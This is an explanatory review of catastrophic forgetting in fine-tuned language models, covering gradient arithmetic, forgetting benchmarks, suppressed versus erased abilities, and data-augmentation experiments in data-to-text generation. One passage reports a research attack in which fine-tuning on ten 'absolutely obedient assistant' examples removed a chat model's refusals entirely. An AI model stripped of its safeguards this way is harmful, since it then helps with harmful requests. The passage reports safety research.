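# Catastrophic forgetting in fine-tuned language models, and whether semi-supervised data or varied outputs reduce it

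## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the question of varied data

Catastrophic forgetting is the large loss of earlier abilities that can occur when a neural network trains on new data. In language models it is mostly a problem in fine-tuning, when a developer trains a general model further for a narrower purpose. A model tuned to call software tools may become worse at chemistry or at refusing harmful requests. Its answers also tend to become more alike.

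Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so one possible remedy for forgetting is to make them larger and more varied, using machine-generated examples if people cannot write enough. Whether this works depends on why models forget, which researchers disagree about.

McCloskey and Cohen named the problem of catastrophic forgetting in 1989, after teaching a small network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one and then the 17 that contain a two. The network's score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos, then to 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, traced the problem to the way such networks store everything they learn in a single set of adjustable numbers, called weights. This sharing also lets a network generalise, so researchers cannot simply remove it.

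### From pretraining to supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it gives high probability to whichever token comes next in a large, varied body of text. The pretrained model writes fluently about almost anything, but it often fails to do what a user asks.

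Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual fix. The developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a desired response y, the reference, and trains the model on those. As Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe it, the model reads the prompt as a fixed prefix and only the response counts towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

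L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss is the sum, over every position t, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reference token. With natural logarithms, a reference token with probability 1 adds 0 to the loss, one with probability 0.2 adds 1.61, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

Fine-tuning is still next-token prediction, but on much less text. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained their largest model on 100 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on between 300,000 and 30 million. In a set that small, a typical prompt has only one answer, and the model may train on that answer many times.

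The gradient, which gives the direction and size of each correction, shows what a single answer does. Klypa and Cherednichenko derive it for the logits:

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ

Here zⱼ is the logit of token j, pⱼ is the probability the model gives it, and qⱼ is the target, which is 1 for the reference token and 0 for all others. Training moves each logit against its gradient. The reference token's logit therefore rises in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to that token's own probability, even if the token would also have been a good answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* with the sentence "I like coffee". When "coffee" is the reference, the logit of "tea" falls more than that of an absurd word, because the pretrained model gave "tea" more probability.

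### A worked example with four wordings

Suppose a prompt has four acceptable answers, wordings A to D, each treated as one token for simplicity. The pretrained model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is 2 bits when all four wordings are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The pretrained model's entropy is 1.85 bits.

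C is the only reference for this prompt in the fine-tuning set. Li and colleagues work through exactly these numbers. The corrections to the four logits are −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1, and a single step of size one raises the probability of C from 0.20 to 0.43. The corrections then shrink, but they don't reach zero unless C reaches probability 1, so a developer who keeps training on the same example may end up with something like the third row below.

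| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| After one step towards C | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.82 |
| Tight fit to C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Optimum for A and C, equally frequent | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Nobody ever marked A, B or D as wrong. They lost their probability because they were absent.

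Now suppose the data contain A and C equally often. The average loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Giving one 0.97 and the other 0.01 would raise the loss to 2.32. Two references therefore keep the model from collapsing onto one wording, which is the intuition behind the hope for varied data. But the probabilities of B and D still fall toward zero, and the entropy falls to 1 bit, from 1.85 before fine-tuning. Only references that appeared in the model's own proportions (40% A, 30% B and so on) would leave the distribution unchanged, because p − q would then average to zero.

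According to *SED-SFT* (2026), some tokens do not need their alternatives preserved, and spreading probability over those alternatives can reduce accuracy. The digits of a correct sum are a likely example.

A bigger limitation is that the example covers only one prompt, so it can't show forgetting on others. A real network computes all its logits from the same weights, so a correction that favours C here also shifts predictions on unrelated prompts, and the SFT loss has no term for those prompts. How far the predictions shift depends on things the example leaves out, such as the learning rate (the size of each step), the number of steps, and the rest of the training mix.

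### Overfitting, forgetting and lost diversity

Fine-tuning can do three kinds of damage that are often confused. Overfitting means the model gets worse on new examples of the task it is being trained on, while improving on the training examples. Forgetting means it gets worse at other tasks. Lost diversity means its outputs vary less in wording (lexical diversity) or meaning (semantic diversity).

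Researchers measure forgetting in different ways, which matters when comparing results. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, report the "drop", which is the average accuracy a model loses across a set of tasks outside its training. Bethune and colleagues instead track the rise in loss on pretraining text. The drop reflects only the abilities tested. Loss on pretraining text reflects a much wider range of abilities, but a small rise is hard to translate into anything a user would notice.

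Overfitting can occur with hardly any forgetting. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters and found that including 1% pretraining text in the training mix stopped the models from forgetting that text. The models' loss on unseen examples of the new task still fell and then rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

A model can also forget without overfitting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a model on science questions and then on tool use. One run finished with 64.26% on the tool-use test, which would look like a success on its own, but the model had catastrophically forgotten the science. Because it did well on unseen cases of its new task, it was not overfitting in any ordinary sense, so overfitting cannot fully explain forgetting.

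Fine-tuning can also make a model's answers less varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko measured this with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much the wording of a model's answers to the same prompt overlaps, with lower scores meaning more variety. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-13B, which had only been pretrained, on about 52,000 instructions with responses. Its answers to a set of short prompts became much less varied, with Self-BLEU rising from 13.9 to 45.0, while the quality of its answers, as rated by another language model, rose from 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5.

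Output can also narrow without any forgetting that a benchmark would detect. If the reference in the example above had been A, the wording the model already preferred, a tight fit would have removed most of the entropy without changing the top answer, which is all that many tests score. Varied output also does not guarantee that a model has kept what it knew. With a different loss function, λ-PR, the same OLMo model produced far more varied text (a Self-BLEU of 3.2), but its quality rating fell to 2.3, and across the models in the study λ-PR did worse on factual questions than ordinary SFT.

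### Terms for the remedies

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples together with examples that are partly or wholly machine-made. *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* (van der Lee, Castro Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) compares two forms of it. In pseudo-labelling, a model trained on the labelled pairs supplies the missing half of unlabelled examples. Given football reports without the matching statistics, for example, it extracts the statistics, and the new pairs join the training set. Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples, such as copies with some words replaced by synonyms. Synonym replacement gives an existing prompt a second, reworded output, much as A joined C in the example, whereas pseudo-labelling of this sort adds new prompts, each with a text that a person wrote.

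On-policy text is sampled from the model being trained, in its current state. Text from people or another model is off-policy, and ordinary SFT uses off-policy text. In reinforcement learning, the best-known on-policy method, the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. Text that the model wrote before fine-tuning began falls somewhere in between, since the model moves away from it as training goes on.

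Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

KL divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and its value depends on their order. The divergence from the pretrained model in the table to the tight fit is 3.48 bits, while the divergence in the opposite direction is 2.07 bits. The first figure is larger because it weights each wording by the pretrained model's probabilities, and that model often used A and B, which the tuned model almost never uses. SFT amounts to minimising the divergence from the references to the model, which Chen and colleagues call forward KL. Reverse KL starts from the model's own samples. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far a tuned model has drifted from its starting point, or add it to the loss to penalise drift.

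LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added matrices. It takes far fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The model can still lose old behaviour, because the added matrices change its outputs for old prompts as well as new ones. Replay means mixing old data, or text that stands in for it, into training on the new task.

### Four explanations, and where they part

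van der Lee and colleagues state the view that puts semi-supervised data forward as a remedy: the model fits a few texts too tightly, and in doing so forgets what it could do as a general language model.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) attribute forgetting to off-policy text, as Chen and colleagues do. Training on such text can move a model far from its starting point even when on-policy training would have found a solution nearby.

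Joshi and colleagues argue that much of the reported forgetting comes from training settings, especially learning rates that developers choose only to improve the score on the new task.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forgetting in Language Models* that models forget because nothing in ordinary fine-tuning preserves their old predictions, and because some models have no spare capacity for new material.

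These explanations overlap, and more than one may be right, but they imply different results for the same experiment. Suppose a developer tunes a model on 1,000 training pairs, finds that it has forgotten a good deal, and tunes again with 9,000 machine-made paraphrases added. If the model forgot because it fit the original pairs too tightly, forgetting should shrink. If off-policy text was the cause, the result should depend on which model wrote the paraphrases, and text from a model other than the one being tuned might not help at all. If the learning rate was too high, the same number of passes over the larger set means ten times as many oversized steps, and lowering the rate would have been better. If the model forgot because nothing in the training data preserved its old predictions, paraphrases of the new task contain little that could do so, and a modest amount of older text should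 help more.

Some of the published results conflict. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting in SFT but leaves the model short of the target score, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues report off-policy runs, one of them in Chen's own setting, that reach comparable scores and forget almost nothing. It is unclear whether several different references protect a model better than one repeated reference, or whether the protection comes from closeness to the model's own way of writing. Another open question is whether narrower output is a symptom of forgetting or a side effect with its own cause. It also matters whether training has erased a seemingly lost ability from the weights or only made the model less likely to use it.

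## What fine-tuned models lose, and whether it is erased or suppressed

A developer can use a few examples to restore an ability that fine-tuning has only suppressed, but has to teach an erased one again. The first studies of forgetting in language systems mostly measured only the fall in test scores.

### Studies from 2019 to 2023

Greco, Plank and colleagues (2019), in *Psycholinguistics meets Continual Learning*, trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple coloured objects. Some questions asked for a property, such as an object's material, and had 15 possible answers. Others asked whether two objects shared a property and had yes-or-no answers. After training on the property questions, the network answered 81% of them correctly. After further training on the yes-or-no questions, it answered none of the property questions correctly. When the network learned the yes-or-no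 questions first, its accuracy on them fell from about 52% to zero after training on the property questions.

A score of zero is worse than chance. Guessing at random from the answers to both tasks would have scored 4% on the property questions and 25% on the yes-or-no questions. The network's errors suggest that it did worse because it mixed up the two kinds of question, probably answering "yes" or "no" when asked for a colour.

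Later writers cite this study for the idea that fitting new data too tightly causes forgetting, but it supports that idea only weakly. The network was not a pretrained language model, and it had 125,654 training examples for each task, which is not a small set. Rehearsal, an older name for replay, did help. Mixing a small number of old examples into the new training kept accuracy on the property questions at 75%.

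In *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, He, Liu and Cho (2019) pretrained a text generator on 2.7 billion words of news, then fine-tuned it on sets of everyday conversations containing 1.2 to 4.5 million words. To test its knowledge, they asked it about 365 terms that had trended on Google in 2016, such as the film *Deadpool*. They scored its replies with BLEU-2, which measures the overlap in words and word pairs with a reference description. The pretrained model scored 0.347. After fine-tuning on one of the conversation sets, it scored 0.162, not far above the 0.124 of a model with no pretraining.

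The fine-tuned model also relied less on the earlier turns of a conversation. When He and colleagues shuffled the words in those turns, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 110% for the pretrained model but only 41% for the fine-tuned one.

He and colleagues stopped training as soon as the loss on unseen conversations began to rise, so the model had lost its knowledge before much overfitting could occur. They also compared the pretrained model on news-style prompts with the fine-tuned models on conversational ones. The pretrained model scored only 0.245 on conversational prompts, so more than half of the apparent loss of knowledge came from the change of prompt.

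Their remedy, mix-review, adds a random sample of pretraining text to each pass over the new data and shrinks the sample with each pass. With 100,000 conversational utterances, a mixing ratio of 4 and a decay of 0.9, the model trains on 400,000 pretraining utterances in the first pass and 360,000 in the second. The mix-review model scored 0.261 on the knowledge test, slightly higher than the pretrained model scored on the same kind of prompt. People who chatted with the models rated it higher for knowledge (3.40 against 2.82), but He and colleagues concede that many of its replies were still boring.

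In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks in a row, from simplifying text to writing headlines. They tracked general knowledge with MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 37.27% to 24.05%, and BLOOMZ-7.1B's from 33.08% to 25.61%.

Blind guessing scores 25%. The models started only 8 to 12 points above that and lost nearly all of it, so these falls are worse than they look. The same floor probably explains why larger models forgot more, which surprised Luo and colleagues. The larger models started higher and fell to about the same score.

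Mixing in 10,000 general instructions helped somewhat. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities questions then fell from 34.72% to 30%, rather than to 26.8%.

### Counting losses one question at a time

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning may still have lost 15 correct answers and gained 15 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare a model's answers to each question before and after training, and count those that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right.

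Some of the 15 losses will be lucky guesses that ran out. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times in four, so 30 wrong answers imply about 10 lucky ones. If the model gets 30% of questions wrong afterwards, about 3 of those 10 will turn into errors by chance alone, which leaves a real loss of 12. In general,

F_true = F − [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] × (1 − a_after)

where F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, a_before and a_after are the model's accuracies, and k is the number of options. If the result is negative, it counts as zero. The formula assumes that a model without the answer picks evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. A fine-tuned model may well guess much as its parent did, in which case fewer lucky guesses would run out and the formula would subtract too much.

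Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 public benchmarks. The table shows some of their totals as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Model | Further training | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General instructions | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
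| s1.1 (32B) | Small set of reasoning examples | 74.3 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker2 (32B) | Large, mixed reasoning set | 74.3 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Large coding set | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Large mathematics set | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

General instruction tuning makes these models forget some of what they knew, but they gain at least as much. They forget far more after heavy training on one narrow subject. OpenMath2, for example, lost more than half of what it had known. INTELLECT-2 forgot little after reinforcement learning, but Harmon and colleagues suspect this is because the training hardly changed it, since it barely improved on the mathematics it had trained for.

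Fine-tuning on the small datasets did little harm. Harmon and colleagues think this is because a few passes over a little data leave most of a model's knowledge intact. This result doesn't fit well with the view that forgetting comes from overfitting to a few texts, but the runs were also short, and longer training on the same examples might have done more harm.

The effects of instruction tuning differ widely between subjects, which the totals don't show. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4.2% of answers and gained 19.0%. Harmon and colleagues also report results for a group they call "culture", which contains only two tests, one on recommending films and one on understanding sports. In that group, Qwen2.5-7B lost 16.5% and gained 5.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3%. Larger Qwen models lost slightly less overall (6.7% at 32 billion parameters against 8.5% at 3 billion), the opposite of what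 Luo and colleagues found.

### Instructions, languages and refusals

Losses are much larger on tests of how a model responds to its user. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models before and after fine-tuning. Sixteen were popular mathematics or coding models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the researchers trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals. Fine-tuning improved the specialised skills. The mathematics models, for example, went from 11.3% to 56.0% on a set of competition problems. But scores on general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

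| Ability | Models tuned for | Parent (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following explicit instructions | Mathematics | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Following explicit instructions | Coding | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | Coding | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Recognising that an input is not food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |
| Replying in the user's language | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |

After training on English descriptions of meals, one of the nutrition models responded to "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. The model probably could still recognize a greeting but had learned to give one kind of answer to every input. Similarly, the network of Greco and colleagues seems to have answered every question with a yes or a no.

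Tang and colleagues found bigger losses than Harmon and colleagues partly because the two groups tested different abilities. Tang and colleagues studied only specialised models and tested them on abilities that the specialised data never exercised. Harmon and colleagues mostly asked multiple-choice questions about knowledge and reasoning.

A single model can show both patterns. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on general data mixed with legal or medical data. After the legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on following instructions, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed this loss. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's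 size and how much it forgot.

However, the choice of model matters a good deal. In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues trained two models on mathematics and then on law. Llama 2-7B lost nearly all of its mathematical ability. With Qwen3-1.7B, plain fine-tuning at a suitably low learning rate did only slightly worse than their proposed remedy, which periodically averages the model's weights with an earlier copy. A remedy that works well on an older model may therefore add little on a newer one.

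The most complete loss described here also took the least training to cause. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated an attack that Qi and colleagues had described in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new identity as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests in a standard test set that it did not comply with, fell from 100% to 0%.

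This was a deliberate attack, so it does not show how much ordinary fine-tuning would reduce refusals. Harmon and colleagues report losses in a "safety" group, including 19.5% of answers for OpenMath2, but that group consists of multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, truthfulness and safety. A model can answer these correctly and still help with a harmful request.

### When a new answer format looks like lost knowledge

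Benchmarks usually use a program to find the answer in a model's output, and fine-tuning can change where the answer is. Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs from the coding models and found answers embedded in Python code. Some models also did not follow the instruction to reply with a letter, and instead wrote the number from the correct option. A program that searches for the letter B will mark such an answer wrong.

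Models with extra pretraining on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal when asked questions in an ordinary chat format. One might answer a question about a US president and then continue with a block of code, which made it hard to identify the intended answer. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples in the right format.

Gains can mislead in the same way. A model that has only been pretrained often needs carefully built prompts to bring out its knowledge. Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement after instruction tuning comes from the model responding better to simple prompts rather than from new knowledge.

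A model that no longer answers in the requested format is still worse for anyone whose software depends on that format. But the developer may be able to fix this with a better prompt, and teaching the model the facts again would waste effort.

### The recovery test

Researchers can test whether an ability survived fine-tuning by trying to restore it with a new prompt or a little retraining. If that works, and the prompt or retraining could not have taught the ability from scratch, then the ability must still have been in the weights.

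According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that fine-tuning suppresses abilities rather than erasing them, by skewing how a model implicitly infers its task. The carbohydrate answer to "Hello, world!" and the effect of worked examples on the coding models both fit this account well.

Zheng and colleagues ran a cleaner test using 200,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them, then trained it to answer questions about the same people. Finally, they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training data. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

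They then retrained the damaged model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and still 96% at the end of the new training. If the facts had been erased, accuracy should have been close to zero, because the retraining questions did not contain them and the model could not have learned about fictional people anywhere else.

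Zheng and colleagues counted an old answer as correct before recovery if its first token was right, but required the whole answer to match afterward, so the comparison, if anything, understates the recovery. The main weakness is that they retrained on half of the old questions, which is a lot of data. The experiment is strong evidence that the facts survived, but weaker evidence that they would be easy to recover in a real model.

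They call this "spurious forgetting". They argue that a model needs both the underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand, and that the early steps of new training undo the alignment. An analysis of the weights supports this explanation. The first 150 steps changed the weights within nearly the same set of directions that the old question training had used. Later steps moved them in quite different directions, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input.

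This suggested freezing the bottom layers during the new training. Accuracy on the old questions then ended at 44%, compared with 11% for ordinary fine-tuning and at most 22% for the other methods tested without stored data. That is still far below the 96% that the model evidently had the knowledge to answer. Freezing may not help in other settings, since He and colleagues had seen little or no benefit from it in their dialogue models.

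*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) proposes that such losses appear quickly and are easy to reverse because task alignment is mostly only a few tokens deep. If so, new training could make the rest of an answer go wrong just by changing how it begins, and a small correction to the opening would fix it.

Refusals came back even faster than the invented facts. Zheng and colleagues collected ten harmful instructions and had the original Llama model write refusals to them. After ten passes of training on these examples, the compromised model's safety score rose from 0% to about 99%.

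This result is not conclusive, because ten examples of refusal might teach almost any chat model to refuse, even one that had kept nothing from its earlier safety training. The test set also contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training, and check whether the repaired model still answered harmless questions.

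Some evidence from ordinary tasks also suggests that lost abilities can be suppressed rather than erased. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of eight tasks in sequence, accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes dropped to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones. Unrelated training should not have restored an ability that had been erased.

### Knowledge that does not come back

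Recovery has limits, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to find in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters for ten passes over a set of instructions. At various points, they trained a copy of the model on ordinary web text, using as many tokens as one pass over the instructions. They wanted to return the model to its old style without teaching it anything new, so they chose passages that a Llama model already predicted well and had probably seen in pretraining.

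However long the fine-tuning had lasted, this treatment restored the model's style, returning its perplexity on other web text to about the original level. It restored the model's knowledge only in the early stage of fine-tuning. At that stage, scores on MMLU and on ARC, a set of science questions, were mostly below the original model's, and the treatment brought them back to the original level or above it. Late in fine-tuning, the treated models still scored clearly below the original. Zhang and colleagues call the first stage pseudo forgetting and the second actual forgetting.

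This is probably the best evidence that ordinary instruction tuning can erase knowledge from a fairly large model. The web text might have accidentally taught the model a few facts, but that would have made recovery look easier, so it cannot explain the late failures.

If an ability returns after training that could not have taught it, it must have been there already. A failed recovery is weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short. Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of web text at every stage, although a model that has moved further from its starting point might need more. Training the late copies for longer would show whether the gap closes.

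There are other signs of real loss. In the experiment with fictional people, recoverable accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 96%, which suggests that a few facts were erased while the model learned new ones. Marek and colleagues found that models already close to their storage capacity could not learn new material without overwriting old material. So suppression and erasure can both occur in the same model, and the evidence so far suggests that suppression comes first.

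Zhang and colleagues attribute the later stage partly to memorisation. The models became increasingly certain of their answers as fine-tuning went on, and a separate test showed that they had memorised their training examples. This somewhat supports the view that fitting the training data too closely causes forgetting, or at least permanent forgetting. But ten passes over the same instructions also involve ten times as many updates as one pass, so the experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of longer training.

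## The view that too tight a fit to little data is the cause, and semi-supervised data a remedy

If a model forgets because it memorises a few texts, training it on more texts should protect it, because a larger set with more varied wording is harder to memorise.

van der Lee and colleagues ran what is probably the most thorough direct test of this idea. They preregistered the study, which means that they put their predictions on record before running it. They predicted that extending the training data by machine would make a fine-tuned model's output both better and more diverse, and that quality would improve most on small datasets. They expected more diversity because the added text should keep the model from forgetting the varied language of its pretraining, and they cited the picture-question experiment of Greco and colleagues as evidence of such forgetting.

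Many of the results agreed with the predictions. It is much less clear that they did so for the predicted reason.

### Turning data into sentences

Data-to-text generation is the task of writing text that expresses a given set of facts. A typical input says that a restaurant called Wildwood is a pub, serves Indian food, stands in the city centre, does not suit families and is near Raja Indian Cuisine. The developer joins these facts into one string, with markers between them, and trains a model to turn the string into a sentence or two. Training pairs are scarce because people seldom publish a text together with the exact facts behind it.

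The researchers fine-tuned T5-large for English and mT5-large, its multilingual relative, for Dutch. T5 turns one text into another. Kale and Rastogi (2020) explain in *Text-to-Text Pre-Training for Data-to-Text Tasks* that it learned in pretraining to fill gaps in web text, and to translate, summarise, answer questions and classify text. None of these tasks involved writing from structured data.

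The training pairs came from three collections. CACAPO contains English and Dutch sentences from real news reports on weather, sport, stocks and incidents such as traffic accidents, paired with the facts that annotators found in them. For WebNLG, paid online workers wrote sentences to express facts from DBpedia, a database based on Wikipedia. E2E contains restaurant descriptions that online workers wrote in the same way. It is the largest and most repetitive collection, with 42,061 texts for only 4,862 different records. The researchers split the data into 19 domains (eight in CACAPO, ten in WebNLG, and E2E as a whole) and trained a separate model for each.

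### Two ways to enlarge a dataset

The researchers augmented the data by making altered copies of each training sentence with BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. A tagging program first picked out the nouns, adjectives, adverbs and numerals to replace. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers used a technique called dropout to set about a fifth of each chosen word's numbers to zero at random. BERT then tended to predict near-synonyms. If the word had been removed entirely, BERT would have predicted any word that fit the gap, and if it had been left intact, BERT would mostly have predicted the same word again.

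A program ranked the suggestions by their similarity to the original word in context and kept only those scoring above 0.9. It also removed word fragments, punctuation and words already in the sentence. The best suggestion for every position went into one copy of the sentence, the second-best suggestions into another, and so on for up to 20 copies. The researchers then kept the 1, 2, 5 or 10 copies most similar to the original, depending on how large a training set they wanted.

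The datasets mark which words express which fact, so the program could change the record to match the text, as it did when "numerous bullets" became "many bullets". But the replacements were not always synonyms. In the researchers' example, a question about this afternoon's weather in Preston becomes one about this evening's air in Manchester. Some copies were also ungrammatical, such as "Five woman were among the victim". In most domains, a grammar checker found about 0.1 to 0.2 more errors per text in the copies than in the originals.

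Pseudo-labelling used human-written sentences that had not been paired with data. The researchers trained another T5-large (mT5-large for Dutch) on the labelled pairs in reverse, to produce the record from the sentence. After 30 passes over the pairs, they ran this model on the unlabelled sentences and added each sentence, with its predicted record, to the generator's training set. The predicted records might be wrong, but people had usually written the sentences that the generator learned to produce.

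For CACAPO, they collected up to 1,000 new articles per domain from the same websites as the originals. For WebNLG, they used the opening paragraphs of up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles per domain. They had no comparable source for E2E, so they used E2E+, a copy of E2E in which other researchers had replaced the names and foods. This added hardly any new sentence structures. For example, "Blue Spice serves highly rated Chinese food" became "El Charro serves highly rated Timorese food".

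| Dataset | Original pairs | With augmentation | With pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CACAPO, Dutch | 7,367 | 80,537 | 57,251 |
| CACAPO, English | 7,923 | 86,648 | 82,528 |
| WebNLG | 24,404 | 267,478 | 62,393 |
| E2E | 42,061 | 459,956 | 93,487 |

These are the largest extensions that the researchers tried, and the results below are for models trained on them.

### Word overlap and human ratings

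The main automatic measure of quality was BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how much a model's wording overlaps with that of reference texts.

| Dataset | Untrained weights | No extension | Augmentation | Pseudo-labelling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACAPO, Dutch | 23.21 | 33.94 | 38.30 | 54.25 | 50.84 |
| CACAPO, English | 3.89 | 30.50 | 24.37 | 36.21 | 36.18 |
| WebNLG | 27.69 | 47.91 | 27.71 | 44.55 | 39.70 |
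| E2E | 35.12 | 66.05 | 28.41 | 50.51 | 51.49 |

The model with untrained weights has the same structure as T5 but no pretraining, so it learns only from the fine-tuning pairs. Van der Lee and colleagues added this useful control in the journal version of their 2022 preprint.

By this measure, pseudo-labelling raised scores on CACAPO and lowered them on the two larger datasets. Augmentation helped only in Dutch, and almost entirely in one domain. The score for Dutch weather reports rose from 24.28 to 49.07, while the score for sport hardly changed and the score for stocks fell. On WebNLG and E2E, the augmented models scored no better than models without pretraining, and sometimes worse.

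The researchers also recruited 193 native speakers of English or Dutch online to rate 2,280 texts, with five ratings for each. Seven language experts counted the errors in the 15 worst-rated texts for each system and dataset.

| Measure | No extension | Augmentation | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 4.74 | 5.79 |
| Correctness (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 4.47 | 5.56 |
| Grammaticality (1 to 4) | 2.90 | 2.89 | 3.42 |
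| Errors in the worst texts | 145 | 154 | 87 |

People clearly preferred the pseudo-labelled system, including on fluency and grammar for every dataset. Its worst texts contained one case of needless repetition and 6 sentences with missing parts, compared with 17 and 16 for the model with no extension. But they were hardly more faithful to the data, with 28 cases of invented information instead of 29, and 19 omissions instead of 22. The experts who counted these errors agreed only moderately, so small differences in the counts mean little.

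### Why BLEU and the raters disagree

On E2E, pseudo-labelling lowered the model's BLEU score by more than 15 points but raised its fluency rating from 5.08 to 6.26. Augmentation lowered the BLEU score by nearly 38 points and left the fluency rating almost unchanged, at 5.06.

Some of this comes from how BLEU works. In its usual form, BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. Suppose the reference is "According to Baltimore police there are three suspects", and a model writes "authorities" instead of "police". Then 7 of 8 words match, 5 of 7 pairs, 3 of 6 triples and 1 of 5 runs of four:

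(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

A single harmless synonym halved the score. Van der Lee and colleagues point out that the texts in E2E and most of WebNLG are similar to one another. A model trained only on such texts will match the references closely, while one also trained on Wikipedia may express the same facts equally well in other words.

More recent work supports this explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned T5-large with newer models prompted with only instructions and a few examples. On one benchmark, T5-large scored 58.57 BLEU and GPT-5 mini scored 51.94. Yet the prompted models left out and contradicted fewer facts than the fine-tuned ones. BLEU and similar scores agreed only weakly with checks that used language models to compare each text with its data.

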